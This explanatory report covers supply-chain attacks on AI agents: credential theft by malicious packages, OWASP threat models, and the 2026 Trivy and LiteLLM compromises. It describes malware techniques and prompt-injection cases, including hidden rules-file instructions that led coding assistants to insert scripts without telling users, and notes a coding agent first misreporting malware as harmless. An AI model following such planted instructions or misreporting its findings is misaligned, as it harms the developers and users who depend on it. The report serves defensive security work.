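# Supply-chain compromise of AI agents: dependencies, credentials and containment

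## How installed code reaches an AI agent's credentials

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker alters a library, build tool or code repository that the target depends on, and the target's own systems then fetch and run the attacker's code. Programmers have dealt with such attacks for years, but AI agents are a new target. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent keeps state over many turns and pursues plans. An agent needs credentials to change anything in the outside world. These are the keys and tokens that give access to email, code, cloud accounts and the services that run the model. Code that runs alongside the agent can steal them, and the damage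 then depends on which credentials it can reach and how long they keep working.

### The parts of a coding agent

A software company might run a coding agent to fix small bugs. When an employee labels an issue, the agent reads it, edits the code, runs the tests and files a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. A human reviews the proposal before accepting it.

The language model usually runs in a provider's data centre. It receives text and returns text, some of which requests a tool, and it needs no credentials to do this. The agent framework, a program on the company's own machine, sends text to the model and carries out the tool requests that come back. It needs a key to reach the model. Tool servers are separate programs that give the agent particular abilities, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The tool server for a code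 host such as GitHub holds a token that lets it push branches and open pull requests. An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, for a task such as writing release notes the company's way. A skill needs no key of its own because its scripts run with the credentials the agent already has.

Some companies connect their agents to models through an LLM gateway, a server that forwards requests to many model providers and stores their keys. The coding agent then holds only a gateway key, which an administrator can limit or cancel. This protects the provider keys if someone steals credentials from the agent's machine, but it makes the gateway a much more valuable target than any single agent.

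The build pipeline is the automated system that tests, builds and publishes the company's software. It is separate from the agent, but every pull request triggers it, and it usually has access to secrets, such as the token used to upload finished releases.

Third parties make most of these parts. *ASI04*, an unofficial guide for practitioners, lists eight kinds of component that an agent can pull in, including frameworks, tool libraries, prompt templates, stored memories and other agents. It warns that nobody versions, signs or audits many of them.

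What a compromised component can steal depends on where it runs. A process's execution context is everything it can read or use, including files, environment variables, network access and credentials. If the company runs the framework, the tool servers and the test suite under one user account in one container, they share most of their execution context, and a flaw in any of them exposes the keys of all of them. If the gateway runs on a separate machine, a package on the agent's machine can send it requests but cannot open its key store.

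### How a package gets in without review

A developer who builds an agent lists perhaps a dozen packages as its direct dependencies. Those packages depend on others, which depend on others in turn, and the installer fetches them all from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package installed only because another package needs it is an inherited, or transitive, dependency. The developer may never have heard of it, but it runs with the same rights as a direct dependency.

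Dependency lists usually give a range of acceptable versions, such as any release from 2.0 up to but not including 3.0, so that bug fixes arrive automatically. At each installation, the installer typically picks the newest release in that range. Two installations of the same agent a day apart can therefore contain different code, and systems that rebuild in the morning can install a malicious release published overnight.

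Developers can pin dependencies with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in the tree, including indirect dependencies. It usually also records a cryptographic hash of each file, which changes if any byte of the file changes. Pinning to a hash is stricter than pinning to a version label, because some sources let a publisher move a label, such as a Git tag, to different code. Neither kind of pin helps if the installer ignores the lock file or if the recorded version was already malicious when it was pinned.

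Agents loosen this arrangement. When a test fails because a package is missing, the obvious fix is to install the package, and a coding agent with a command line and network access can do that in seconds. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a structured review of research on agent supply chains, that agents routinely treat installation as "a functional step rather than a security-sensitive operation". That is plausible, but they cite a paper about agents that hack websites, so the claim should not be read as a measured rate.

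The package an agent tries to install may not exist, because language models sometimes invent package names. If an attacker has registered the invented name in advance, the installation succeeds when it should have failed. Yang and colleagues call this hallucination squatting. They cite a 2025 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues in which the same invented names recurred across models and prompts. Attackers need this recurrence to predict which names to register.

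Tool servers are another risk because some come with setup instructions that make the framework fetch the server from a registry at launch. If those instructions don't specify a version, the framework may start running the newest release even if nobody has changed the setup.

Human review of the pull request comes too late to protect the credentials. If the agent adds a package to the project's dependency list, the build pipeline typically installs it to test the change, possibly hours before a reviewer looks at the pull request. Code hosts commonly withhold secrets from pull requests that outsiders send from their own copies of a repository, but an agent that pushes branches to the company's own repository can count as an insider, so its test runs may receive the secrets.

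### The moments at which package code runs

Installing a package may execute code, although downloading it does not by itself. npm has long supported scripts that run automatically during installation. In Python, the installer only unpacks a wheel, the ready-built form of a package, but for a source distribution it first runs the package's own build code. Yang and colleagues point out that when an agent selects a harmless tool, a malicious dependency inherited through that tool can therefore execute before the agent has used the tool.

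Code that runs at Python startup is less familiar to defenders and more awkward for them to deal with. Each time the Python interpreter starts, it normally searches the directory of installed packages for small configuration files whose names end in .pth. These files are meant to add folders to the list where Python looks for modules, but the interpreter also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement. A package can add a .pth file during a normal installation, including when it is installed from a wheel. The file then acts as a startup hook, and its code runs whenever Python starts in that installation, even if no program ever uses the package.

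For the coding agent, the hook runs at the start of the framework, each Python tool server that shares the installation, the test runner and any throwaway script the agent writes. Each of these processes may hold different secrets. A defender who finds no use of the suspect package in the company's source code would be wrong to conclude that the package lay dormant. A malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source LLM gateway, carried a hook of this kind in March 2026.

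Installed code usually runs on import. Python executes a package's top-level code the first time a program imports it, and importing one package usually imports its dependencies too. JavaScript modules work in much the same way. *ASI04* describes a hypothetical attack that relies on this. A minor release of a popular tool library is malicious, and its initialization routine reads the variables that hold model, database and cloud keys and sends the keys to the attacker. The routine runs only inside an agent framework and stays inactive in test suites, so ordinary tests of the release don't detect it.

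A build job combines all these moments on a machine that holds secrets. It checks out the code, installs the dependencies, starts interpreters, runs the tests and perhaps publishes the result. Many of the packages it uses, such as test runners, formatters and security scanners, never ship with the product, and teams tend to look at those less closely. Code in a build job can also alter what the job publishes, which gives other companies that use the release a compromised dependency.

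### What the code can read

The easiest place for installed code to find credentials is in environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Operators put keys there to keep them out of the source code. Any package in the process can read all of the variables, and by default every program that the process launches can too.

Installed code can also read credentials from files. Command-line tools for cloud accounts, code hosts, registries and remote login keep tokens and private keys in standard places in the user's home directory. A developer's laptop may contain credentials accumulated over years, including keys unrelated to the agent's work, while a fresh container used only for the agent may contain none. Compromising the same coding agent is therefore much worse on a laptop than in such a container.

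On Linux, code can usually read the environment variables of other processes that run under the same user account. With administrator rights, or where the system's settings are lax, it can also read their memory. A build service can give a secret only to the step that needs it and blank the secret out of the log. But the runner, the program that carries out the job on the build machine, holds the job's secrets in its own memory, so code with administrator rights can search that memory and find secrets the company meant for a different step.

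Machines rented from a cloud provider have another source of credentials besides the disk. Programs on the machine can reach a metadata service, closed to outsiders, that returns temporary credentials for whatever role an administrator has assigned to the machine. This spares programs from storing keys, but it also lets a package running inside the agent request those credentials. Newer versions of these services require a session token first, as a safeguard against outsiders who trick a web server into fetching an internal address. But code already running on the machine can obtain the token like any other local program.

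A gateway may encrypt provider keys in its database, but it has to decrypt the right key to forward a request. Any package that the gateway process loads can therefore reach the means of decryption too. A compromised dependency inside the gateway can expose the keys to every provider, for every team that shares them, whereas the same dependency on the agent's machine exposes one gateway key.

Credentials can leak through logs, which are easy to overlook. An agent typically leaves a long transcript of tool requests, command output and error messages. A token that appears once in the output stays in the transcript, which is often sent to a monitoring service that other people can read. Masking usually works by matching the exact text of a known secret, so it misses encoded copies.

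### The code route and the instruction route

None of these thefts requires a mistake by the model. The operating system determines what a process may do mainly by the user account it runs under, and an online service determines access by the token it receives. Neither check depends on which package made the request, and Python and JavaScript do not ordinarily isolate packages from one another within a process. A library four levels down the dependency tree can therefore act with the agent's permissions before the model receives its first prompt. The model's safety training, the system prompt and the dialogue that asks a human to approve risky tool calls do not affect what the library does. At most, the human approved the installation of the project's dependencies, and that one approval covered every package in the tree.

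On the instruction route, the attacker supplies text instead of code, and the text steers the model into misusing tools it legitimately has. The text can be in a skill, a tool's description, a web page or a document. SC Media describes a demonstration by the security company Pillar Security that used rules files, which contain standing instructions for coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The researchers hid malicious instructions in these files with invisible Unicode characters. The assistants followed them, inserted an external script into the code they generated, and did not mention it in their replies. Developers share rules files in communities and project templates, so one poisoned file can reach many developers.

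Prompt injection and malicious packages call for different defences. An injected instruction works only if the model follows it, so its success varies with the model and the wording, and the harm cannot exceed what the agent's tools permit. Installed code does not depend on the model's response, and it can open files for which the agent has no tool. A successful injection generally leaves a strange tool call in the agent's transcript, whereas a malicious package leaves an ordinary-looking installation there and an unexplained network connection elsewhere. Chu formalises this difference in a theorem that, within his seven-layer model of an agent, a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack that stays within another. Real incidents often cross layers, which limits the theorem's reach, but a filter that inspects the text entering a coding agent's model will still not detect a package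 that reads a credentials file.

One route can also lead to another. In Yang and colleagues' running example, an agent searches the web for conference hotels, reads a blog post that promises a discount, and installs a Python library that the post recommends, which then carries out the attack. Skills make the step from reading text to running code very short, since the instructions and scripts arrive in one package.

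Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* points out that an ordinary dependency delivers code, but an agent's dependency can also deliver instructions. A change to a tool's description alters the agent's behaviour without changing the code that a reviewer would compare. According to OWASP, an attacker placed a destructive prompt in the GitHub repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, in 2025. Amazon unknowingly published it in an official release that reached thousands of developers, though the prompt failed to work as intended. The attacker used an ordinary supply-chain route but relied on the model to do the harm.

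### Where the threat models draw the boundary

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of security risks, issued its first top ten for agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The fourth entry, ASI04, is Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026) quotes at length. The entry covers third-party agents, tools and related artefacts that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit", whether the operator fixed them in advance or the agent acquired them while running. These include models, plug-ins, datasets, other agents, registries and update channels. A matching entry in OWASP's more detailed threat taxonomy, published alongside the list, explicitly lists libraries and poisoned build environments, and includes arbitrary code execution among the results.

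OWASP's test is therefore who supplied the component. Yang and colleagues instead divide the supply chain by time into a static part, the libraries and binaries that developers declare and can check before deployment, and a dynamic part, which the agent assembles as it works. Their adversary, which they call the Man-in-the-Environment, plants documents and tools in public places and waits for an agent to fetch them. It does not touch model weights, system prompts or hosting infrastructure.

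This leaves the two schemes at odds over quite ordinary cases.

| Case | OWASP's agent list | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The operator installs a poisoned library before deployment | Supply chain (ASI04) | Static supply chain, outside their adversary model |
| The agent installs the same library during a task | Supply chain (ASI04), overlapping with unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Tool supply chain |
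| A web page contains hostile instructions | Goal hijack (ASI01) | Data supply chain |
| Someone plants false entries in the agent's memory | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Data supply chain |

OWASP's boundary is more useful for the theft of credentials by installed code, because the loss is the same whether the library arrived at build time or in the middle of a task. But OWASP splits a single incident across several entries. According to the summary by Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, malicious package installs appear among the examples of ASI05, while API keys and OAuth tokens belong to ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. A company that assigns the ten risks to ten owners could find that nobody is responsible for the whole path from package to stolen key. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos,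 Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates ASI04 with an exploit of GitHub's MCP server in which text planted in a public issue led agents to leak private data. That example is an odd fit here because it belongs to the instruction route.

What Yang and colleagues contribute is a sharper description of the thing under attack. They divide the use of a tool into discovery (the agent picks a tool), implementation (the system loads the tool's code) and invocation (the tool runs), and they write the last of these as

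Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

Here T is the tool, θ the arguments the agent passes to it, C the execution context with its credentials, o the output and Δ the side effects. In their account of invocation attacks, the adversary uses the model to misdirect a legitimate tool into exposing parts of C. An installed package's code runs earlier, in the implementation phase, and can read C directly if the credentials are already in the process. The coding agent's credentials are present from the start because the framework loads its keys at launch. This suggests keeping C small when untrusted code loads, a remedy that doesn't involve the model.

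Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security and found that the literature concentrated on jailbreaks and prompt injection, while supply-chain attacks on the wider ecosystem were among the neglected subjects. Chu did the sorting alone, and the search largely left out vendor advisories and incident reports, where compromised packages usually come to light. The count therefore mainly reflects academic papers, and incidents may well follow a different pattern.

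### Kinds of credential

A token is a string that grants its holder access to a service without a password. Most credentials that agents carry work this way, and the service does not check who is presenting them. According to OWASP's taxonomy, a thief with an agent's own long-term identity can also call services directly, bypassing the conversation and its guardrails.

How useful a stolen credential is to an attacker depends on how long it stays valid, its scope (the actions and resources it permits) and who can revoke (disable) it. The values below are typical, but they vary by provider, and administrators can often tighten them.

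| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Often no expiry date | A project or a whole account | The account's administrator or the provider |
| Personal access token | Days to unlimited, depending on settings | The user's own rights on a code host, or chosen repositories and actions | The user or the host; an organization can often block its use on its own repositories |
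| OAuth access token | Minutes to hours | What the user agreed to on the consent screen | The provider, though some services accept the token until it expires |
| OAuth refresh token | Days to unlimited | New access tokens within the same consent | The user, by disconnecting the application; the provider; often a workplace administrator |
| Workload identity token | Minutes to hours | Whatever the receiving service grants to that particular job or machine | Usually nobody; an administrator changes the rules that accept it |

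An API key identifies an account or project rather than a particular person. The coding agent's gateway key and the provider keys inside the gateway are API keys. A personal access token represents a named user. If an employee set up the coding agent with her own broadly scoped token, the agent can write to every repository she can, even though it needs access to only one. Anyone who steals the token gets the same access.

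OAuth is the standard behind the screens where a user allows one application to act in another. It gives the application an access token to send with each request and a refresh token to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. A short-lived access token therefore gives little protection if an attacker finds the refresh token in the same file. Some services also require the application's own secret before they issue a new access token, but code that runs inside the application can usually read that secret too.

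A workload identity token is a statement, signed by a platform such as a build service or cloud provider, that a particular job is running there. The job exchanges the token for brief access to another service, so nobody has to store a password. Package registries use these tokens for trusted publishing, in which a named build workflow releases a package with a short-lived token instead of a stored key.

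API keys and personal access tokens without an expiry date are long-lived credentials, and refresh tokens often are too. OWASP's taxonomy describes a scenario in which an attacker extracts an agent's long-lived token from badly configured cloud storage and keeps access until someone has "explicitly revoked or rotated" the identity. Rotation, which means replacing a credential with a new one, ends the attacker's access only if the old credential stops working.

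Tokens that expire automatically avoid that problem, since a stolen copy stops working even if the victim never learns of the theft. However, the issuing service will give a new token to any code running in the right job or on the right machine. Malicious code can keep requesting tokens for as long as it remains there, as some recent malware has done, so expiry helps the defender only once that code is gone.

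## From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it in their build pipelines. In March 2026 attackers altered it to steal credentials from those pipelines. Five days later they used stolen release credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source LLM gateway. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, and LiteLLM's maintainers have both published accounts of what went wrong. Together with outside researchers' records, these accounts show how the attackers used credentials stolen from one project to get into the next, although one step remains unproven.

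### The credentials that survived the rotation

According to Aqua Security's *Update* (2026), the attack began in late February, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, and extracted a privileged access token. Akamai (2026) traces the theft to a workflow that used the pull_request_target trigger, which gives a workflow access to secrets even when the pull request comes from an outsider. If the workflow then handles the outsider's code or text carelessly, the outsider can obtain those secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises projects to avoid the trigger altogether because it is hard to use safely.

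The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Aqua later found that the rotation was incomplete and that the attackers had kept their access through credentials that still worked. *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers' security advisory on GitHub, suggests how this may have happened. The team replaced its credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once, so anyone with a token that still worked could have read the new secrets as the team created them.

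The maintainers say only that this is possible, and neither account identifies the surviving credential. If it happened, most of the team's rotation work was wasted, because the team was putting new keys into a store that the attackers could still open.

### The poisoned scanner

A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that a workflow calls by its repository name and, usually, a version tag. Aqua says that at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner, to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. They also used a service account called aqua-bot to trigger Trivy's release automation, which built a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 and published it through the usual download channels.

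A company that had used the same trivy-action tag for years now received different code without changing anything. Each malicious commit copied the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced. The attackers had taken the latest version of the action and replaced one script with their own, which stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so the job finished with the expected output. On GitHub's own build machines, the script searched the runner's memory for secrets. On machines that companies ran themselves, it searched more than 50 file locations that often hold credentials. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that differed from Aqua's by two transposed letters.

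Aqua's page gives the number of redirected tags as 76 in some places and 75 in others. The passages with the lower number carry a mark that Aqua uses for material from Socket, a security company, and Snyk (2026) also counted 75 of 76. All three companies agree that only one tag, 0.35.0, was not redirected, so they differ on the total number of tags. The outside researchers' list was most likely one tag short, though Aqua does not explain the difference.

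It is less clear why 0.35.0 escaped. The maintainers credit a GitHub feature called immutable releases, which they had switched on in early March, after the first breach and before they published that version. Socket says, in an explanation Aqua also reprints, that 0.35.0 already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their base, so they had little to gain from redirecting it. If Socket is right, luck rather than the new safeguard protected 0.35.0. Because of the feature, GitHub also showed "Immutable" badges beside the poisoned tags, and the maintainers could not reuse those tag names after the clean-up, so they republished the old versions under new ones.

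Aqua says its team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but the advisory gives later end times for every component.

| Malicious component | Available from (UTC) | Until (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 |
| setup-trivy tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 |
| trivy-action tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 |
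| Trivy Docker images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 |

The start time for the tags is the earliest suspicious activity in the maintainers' audit log, so the true window may be somewhat shorter. But *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac.me, 2026), an early reconstruction, reports that the aqua-bot account pushed malicious workflows to three Aqua repositories between 21:31 and 21:36, nearly an hour after the supposed containment.

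Workflows that pinned trivy-action to a commit hash generally escaped the compromise. The exception was workflows pinned to a commit from before 9 April 2025. Until that date, trivy-action called setup-trivy without pinning it to a hash, so a clean copy of trivy-action could still fetch the poisoned setup-trivy.

On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public store of container images. At about 21:40 UTC that day, outsiders could see internal Aqua repositories that the attackers had made public on GitHub. Aqua concluded that the attackers had regained access after the initial containment. This was the second time in a month that the response had left them with a working credential. According to GitHub's advisory, they pushed the images with separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, so a clean-up confined to GitHub would not have stopped them.

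Aqua reports no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate secrets, and adopts changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. This is Aqua's assessment of its own products, but the separation it describes would have blocked the route the attackers took.

### TeamPCP

A comment in the stealer named it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP, also known as PCPcat, ShellForce and DeadCatx3, became prominent in late 2025 for breaking into badly configured cloud systems to steal data, mine cryptocurrency and deploy ransomware. Aqua notes that the label could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible because the code and infrastructure resemble the group's earlier work.

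Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy to the npm registry, Aqua's internal GitHub repositories and Checkmarx, another security vendor. The campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a Python library for telephony, on 27 March. On npm, the attackers used publishing tokens stolen from build pipelines to spread a worm from package to package.

The best evidence that the same people attacked Trivy and LiteLLM comes from Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. On the morning of 24 March, a researcher watching TeamPCP's Telegram channel saw a message announcing another large supply-chain attack, followed by a hint about a repository with more than 35,000 stars. Later that day, bot accounts flooded the public discussion of the LiteLLM malware with generic thanks, as they had done with Trivy's. Boost took 95 spam accounts from a sample of the Trivy thread and found 89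 of them in the LiteLLM thread. The Telegram messages are hard to explain if two unrelated groups carried out the attacks, although such groups could have hired the same spammers.

### How the scanner came within reach of LiteLLM's release keys

LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its security tests. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaff, list three factors that contributed to the theft of its release keys.

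The pipeline ran on the build service CircleCI, and all its steps shared one environment, so a compromised step could reach credentials intended for another. Environment variables there held static, long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI and two container registries. The pipeline also installed Trivy without pinning it to a version.

The CircleCI job that ran the Trivy scanner for LiteLLM gave it access to the password for publishing the finished package, which a vulnerability scanner does not need. Boost found over 230 secrets in the scope of that job. CircleCI had masked their values in the log, but the names were legible and covered cloud accounts, production databases, GitHub tokens and dozens of model providers. LiteLLM is meant to connect to every provider, so it presumably needs keys from all of them to test its code.

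Fixing any one of the three factors might have prevented the malicious release. An older, pinned version of Trivy would not have contained the malicious code, and a scanner running in its own environment would have had no access to the release keys. Short-lived credentials would probably have helped too. The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 was available for only about three hours on 19 March, and the attackers used the keys on 24 March. If they stole the keys on 19 March, the keys must still have worked nearly five days later.

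It is unproven how the malicious Trivy got into LiteLLM's systems. The CircleCI job installed Trivy from Aqua's package repository for Debian-based Linux systems, and every run that Boost sampled between 19 and 24 March installed the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action, which rules out the redirected tags as the route. Boost therefore suspects that a developer or some other job downloaded the malicious program directly or ran it from a Docker image. However, GitHub's advisory lists Debian packages among the channels that carried the malicious version, 0.69.4, so a run that Boost did not sample could have installed it during those three hours.

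PyPI also attributes the stolen token to Trivy. So do Dholakia and Jaff, who call this their current understanding and say they hired Mandiant, Google's security firm, to confirm the source. Boost points out that when a LiteLLM maintainer first publicly blamed Trivy, he linked to a page based on outsiders' research, including Boost's own. His statement adds little independent support. Trivy is still the most probable source, given the timing, the common attackers and the exposed keys.

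### Two versions, two triggers

Once the attackers had LiteLLM's publishing credentials, they bypassed its pipeline and uploaded both versions straight to PyPI. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub. LiteLLM's maintainers found no malicious code in the main branch of the source repository, so a developer who checked the new release by reading the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

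FutureSearch, an AI company that used LiteLLM in its own product, discovered the attack. Its *LiteLLM Hack* gives the clearest comparison of the two versions, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the later version contained both kinds of malicious code.

| | Version 1.82.7 | Version 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded on 24 March (UTC) | 10:39 | 10:52 |
| Location of the malicious code | The code of LiteLLM's proxy server | The same code, plus a startup hook |
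| What set it off | A program imported the proxy module | Any Python program started in that installation |
| Who was most at risk | Operators of LiteLLM gateways | Anyone who had the package installed |

Version 1.82.7 generally didn't affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library, since their programs don't normally import the proxy. It was still dangerous because the proxy is the gateway, which stores provider keys. Only 13 minutes later, the attackers released version 1.82.8, which didn't need an import. The short gap suggests that they had prepared most or all of it in advance.

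Boost Security reports that once version 1.82.8 was installed, the malware ran in every subsequent Python process. FutureSearch writes that installing the package was enough to run the malware, and PyPI describes it as running on installation. These descriptions are less exact, because an installer that was already running would not normally execute the new hook. In a build job, though, the next Python program usually starts within seconds.

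Both versions collected cloud credentials, remote-login keys, files of environment variables, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. FutureSearch's first disclosure, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), reports that if 1.82.8 found a suitable token on a cluster of machines managed with Kubernetes, it read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install a back door on every machine.

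### The discovery through Cursor

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, got the new LiteLLM without choosing to install it. The code editor Cursor was open on his Mac and set up to launch a local MCP tool server that his company had mostly stopped using. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, he explains that the launcher automatically downloads a tool server's dependencies each time it needs to set the server up.

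The minute-by-minute record in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) supports this account. Cursor's log shows the download of LiteLLM at 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8. McMahon's own project on the same laptop used a much older version of LiteLLM and had a rule against newer ones, but that rule did not apply to the tool server, which had its own dependencies.

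McMahon noticed the malware only because it had a bug. The startup hook launched a second Python process to carry out the theft, but that process also ran the hook when it started, and launched another. About 11,000 processes soon brought the laptop to a standstill, and he forced it to restart at 11:09. The restart interrupted the malware as it was trying to install itself permanently, leaving an empty file behind.

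McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It first reported, wrongly, that the encoded commands were not malware, because they matched its own usual way of running Python. After he pressed it to keep looking, it found the startup hook among the cached packages at 11:40. He then had it download a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated container, without running the package, to confirm that PyPI was still distributing the malware. At 11:58 he emailed PyPI's security team. When he later reopened Cursor, the editor launched the same tool server and set off the malicious package again.

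The attack code arrived through a dependency of a tool that the editor started automatically. As McMahon stresses, nobody had to trick a language model.

FutureSearch claims to have made the first report to PyPI, which is consistent with PyPI's timing of that report at 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, or 11:58. Another researcher had already opened a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. At 12:49, according to Boost, the attackers closed that issue from Dholakia's GitHub account while bots posted 293 generic comments on it to bury it. Ten minutes later they used the same account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes, including some that held the configuration of customers' production systems. The attackers had evidently stolen more than a PyPI key, so replacing only that key would have left them in control of the GitHub account.

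### How long the packages were available

Published accounts differ by more than two hours on when PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, blocking further downloads. In the table, the quarantine times for the LiteLLM and PyPI accounts are the time of the first upload, 10:39 UTC, plus the duration each account gives.

| Source | Time available | Quarantine (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:19 |
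| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 |
| Red Sky Alliance | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

The two short figures cannot be right, because McMahon downloaded the malicious package from PyPI at 11:58. FutureSearch's own record of the discovery contradicts the 46 minutes in its later analysis. The three-hour figure comes from Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), which gives only approximate times. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight, because its staff quarantined the package and its time for the first report matches an independent record to the minute. The choice of window also affects each source's download count.

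The maintainers had replaced their GitHub, Docker and PyPI keys by 15:09, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, and the malicious versions were gone from PyPI by 15:27. LiteLLM still tells users to be suspicious of any installation or upgrade made before 16:00 that day, which is sensible whatever the exact time of the quarantine. Copies can also remain in local caches, which a quarantine at the registry does not reach.

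### Who escaped and who did not

LiteLLM says the attack did not affect customers who ran its official Docker image. The image installs dependencies at versions fixed in a file, so it did not pick up the new releases from PyPI. This spared many of the gateways where the malware could have done the most damage, though the evidence is the company's own statement. Operators who built their own image that day with an unpinned LiteLLM were not protected.

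The attack also did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service, people who installed the software from the GitHub repository, or people who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. Lock files protected projects that had created them before the attack and did not update them during it. But a lock file protects only the project that uses it. FutureSearch points out that a library's developers can lock their own builds and still publish the library with a loose requirement for LiteLLM, which exposes anyone who newly installs the library. Most of the packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

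Mercor was the first victim to come forward publicly, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). The startup recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Mercor confirmed a security breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Mercor said it had moved to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work.

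The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this, and Nolan could not establish how the gang would have obtained the data. Security researchers believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would be one explanation. Mercor confirmed only the incident and its connection to LiteLLM, not which credentials the malware took or what the thieves accessed with them.

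### The new release pipeline

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases while it checked its code and rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff presented a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the release credentials. They chose trusted publishing for PyPI instead of a stored key. By 27 March they had pinned all their GitHub Actions and were still working on the dependencies in CircleCI. They also planned a waiting period before adopting new package versions.

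On 30 March LiteLLM published version 1.83.0 from the new pipeline. It now also signs its Docker images so users can check that an image came from the project. PyPI confirms that LiteLLM and Telnyx have since adopted trusted publishing.

These changes correspond closely to the three contributing factors. FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would have had to compromise the publishing workflow instead of using a stolen PyPI token. Trusted publishing would have stopped the upload as it happened, but FutureSearch may underestimate these attackers. At Trivy they had published a malicious release through the project's own automation, and at LiteLLM they controlled the chief executive's GitHub account. With that much access, they might have been able to change or start the publishing workflow too.

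PyPI recommends that projects also require a person to approve each release before the workflow can publish it. This makes it harder for attackers to publish a malicious release, though it helps less if they control the approver's account. PyPI also advises developers to protect every account they use for open-source work with two-factor authentication, preferably with a hardware key, which resists phishing.

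## From a leaked agent-platform key to a malicious LiteLLM release, October 2026

LiteLLM's redesigned release pipeline went almost seven months without publishing a malicious release. On 21 October 2026 it built, signed and published one, version 1.107.0, which stole credentials from the machines that ran it. The attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May, not through another project's scanner as in the earlier attack. The key opened a system that runs coding agents, where the attacker found a GitHub token with control over all the company's code.

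Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Mateo Wang, an engineer there, reconstructed the attack in a root-cause analysis on 23 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes the analysis at length and gives its timeline. Outside analyses of the malware support the last part of their account, but the earlier steps rest on LiteLLM's own investigation.

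### A key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM runs its own agents on the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source tool. It opened an early version to the public on 8 May. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to lite-harness, one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the platform and, judging by its name, settings for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

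The team noticed the mistake quickly and overwrote the commit with a force-push, which replaces a branch's history. It listed the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked the master key.

Overwriting the commit gave little protection. GitHub often keeps an overwritten commit, and anyone who knows its identifier can still open it. People who scan public repositories for secrets may also have copied the key before the team acted. Revoking the key would have made every copy useless. LiteLLM had already decided to revoke it but had no check that someone had done so, such as a test that the old key no longer worked.

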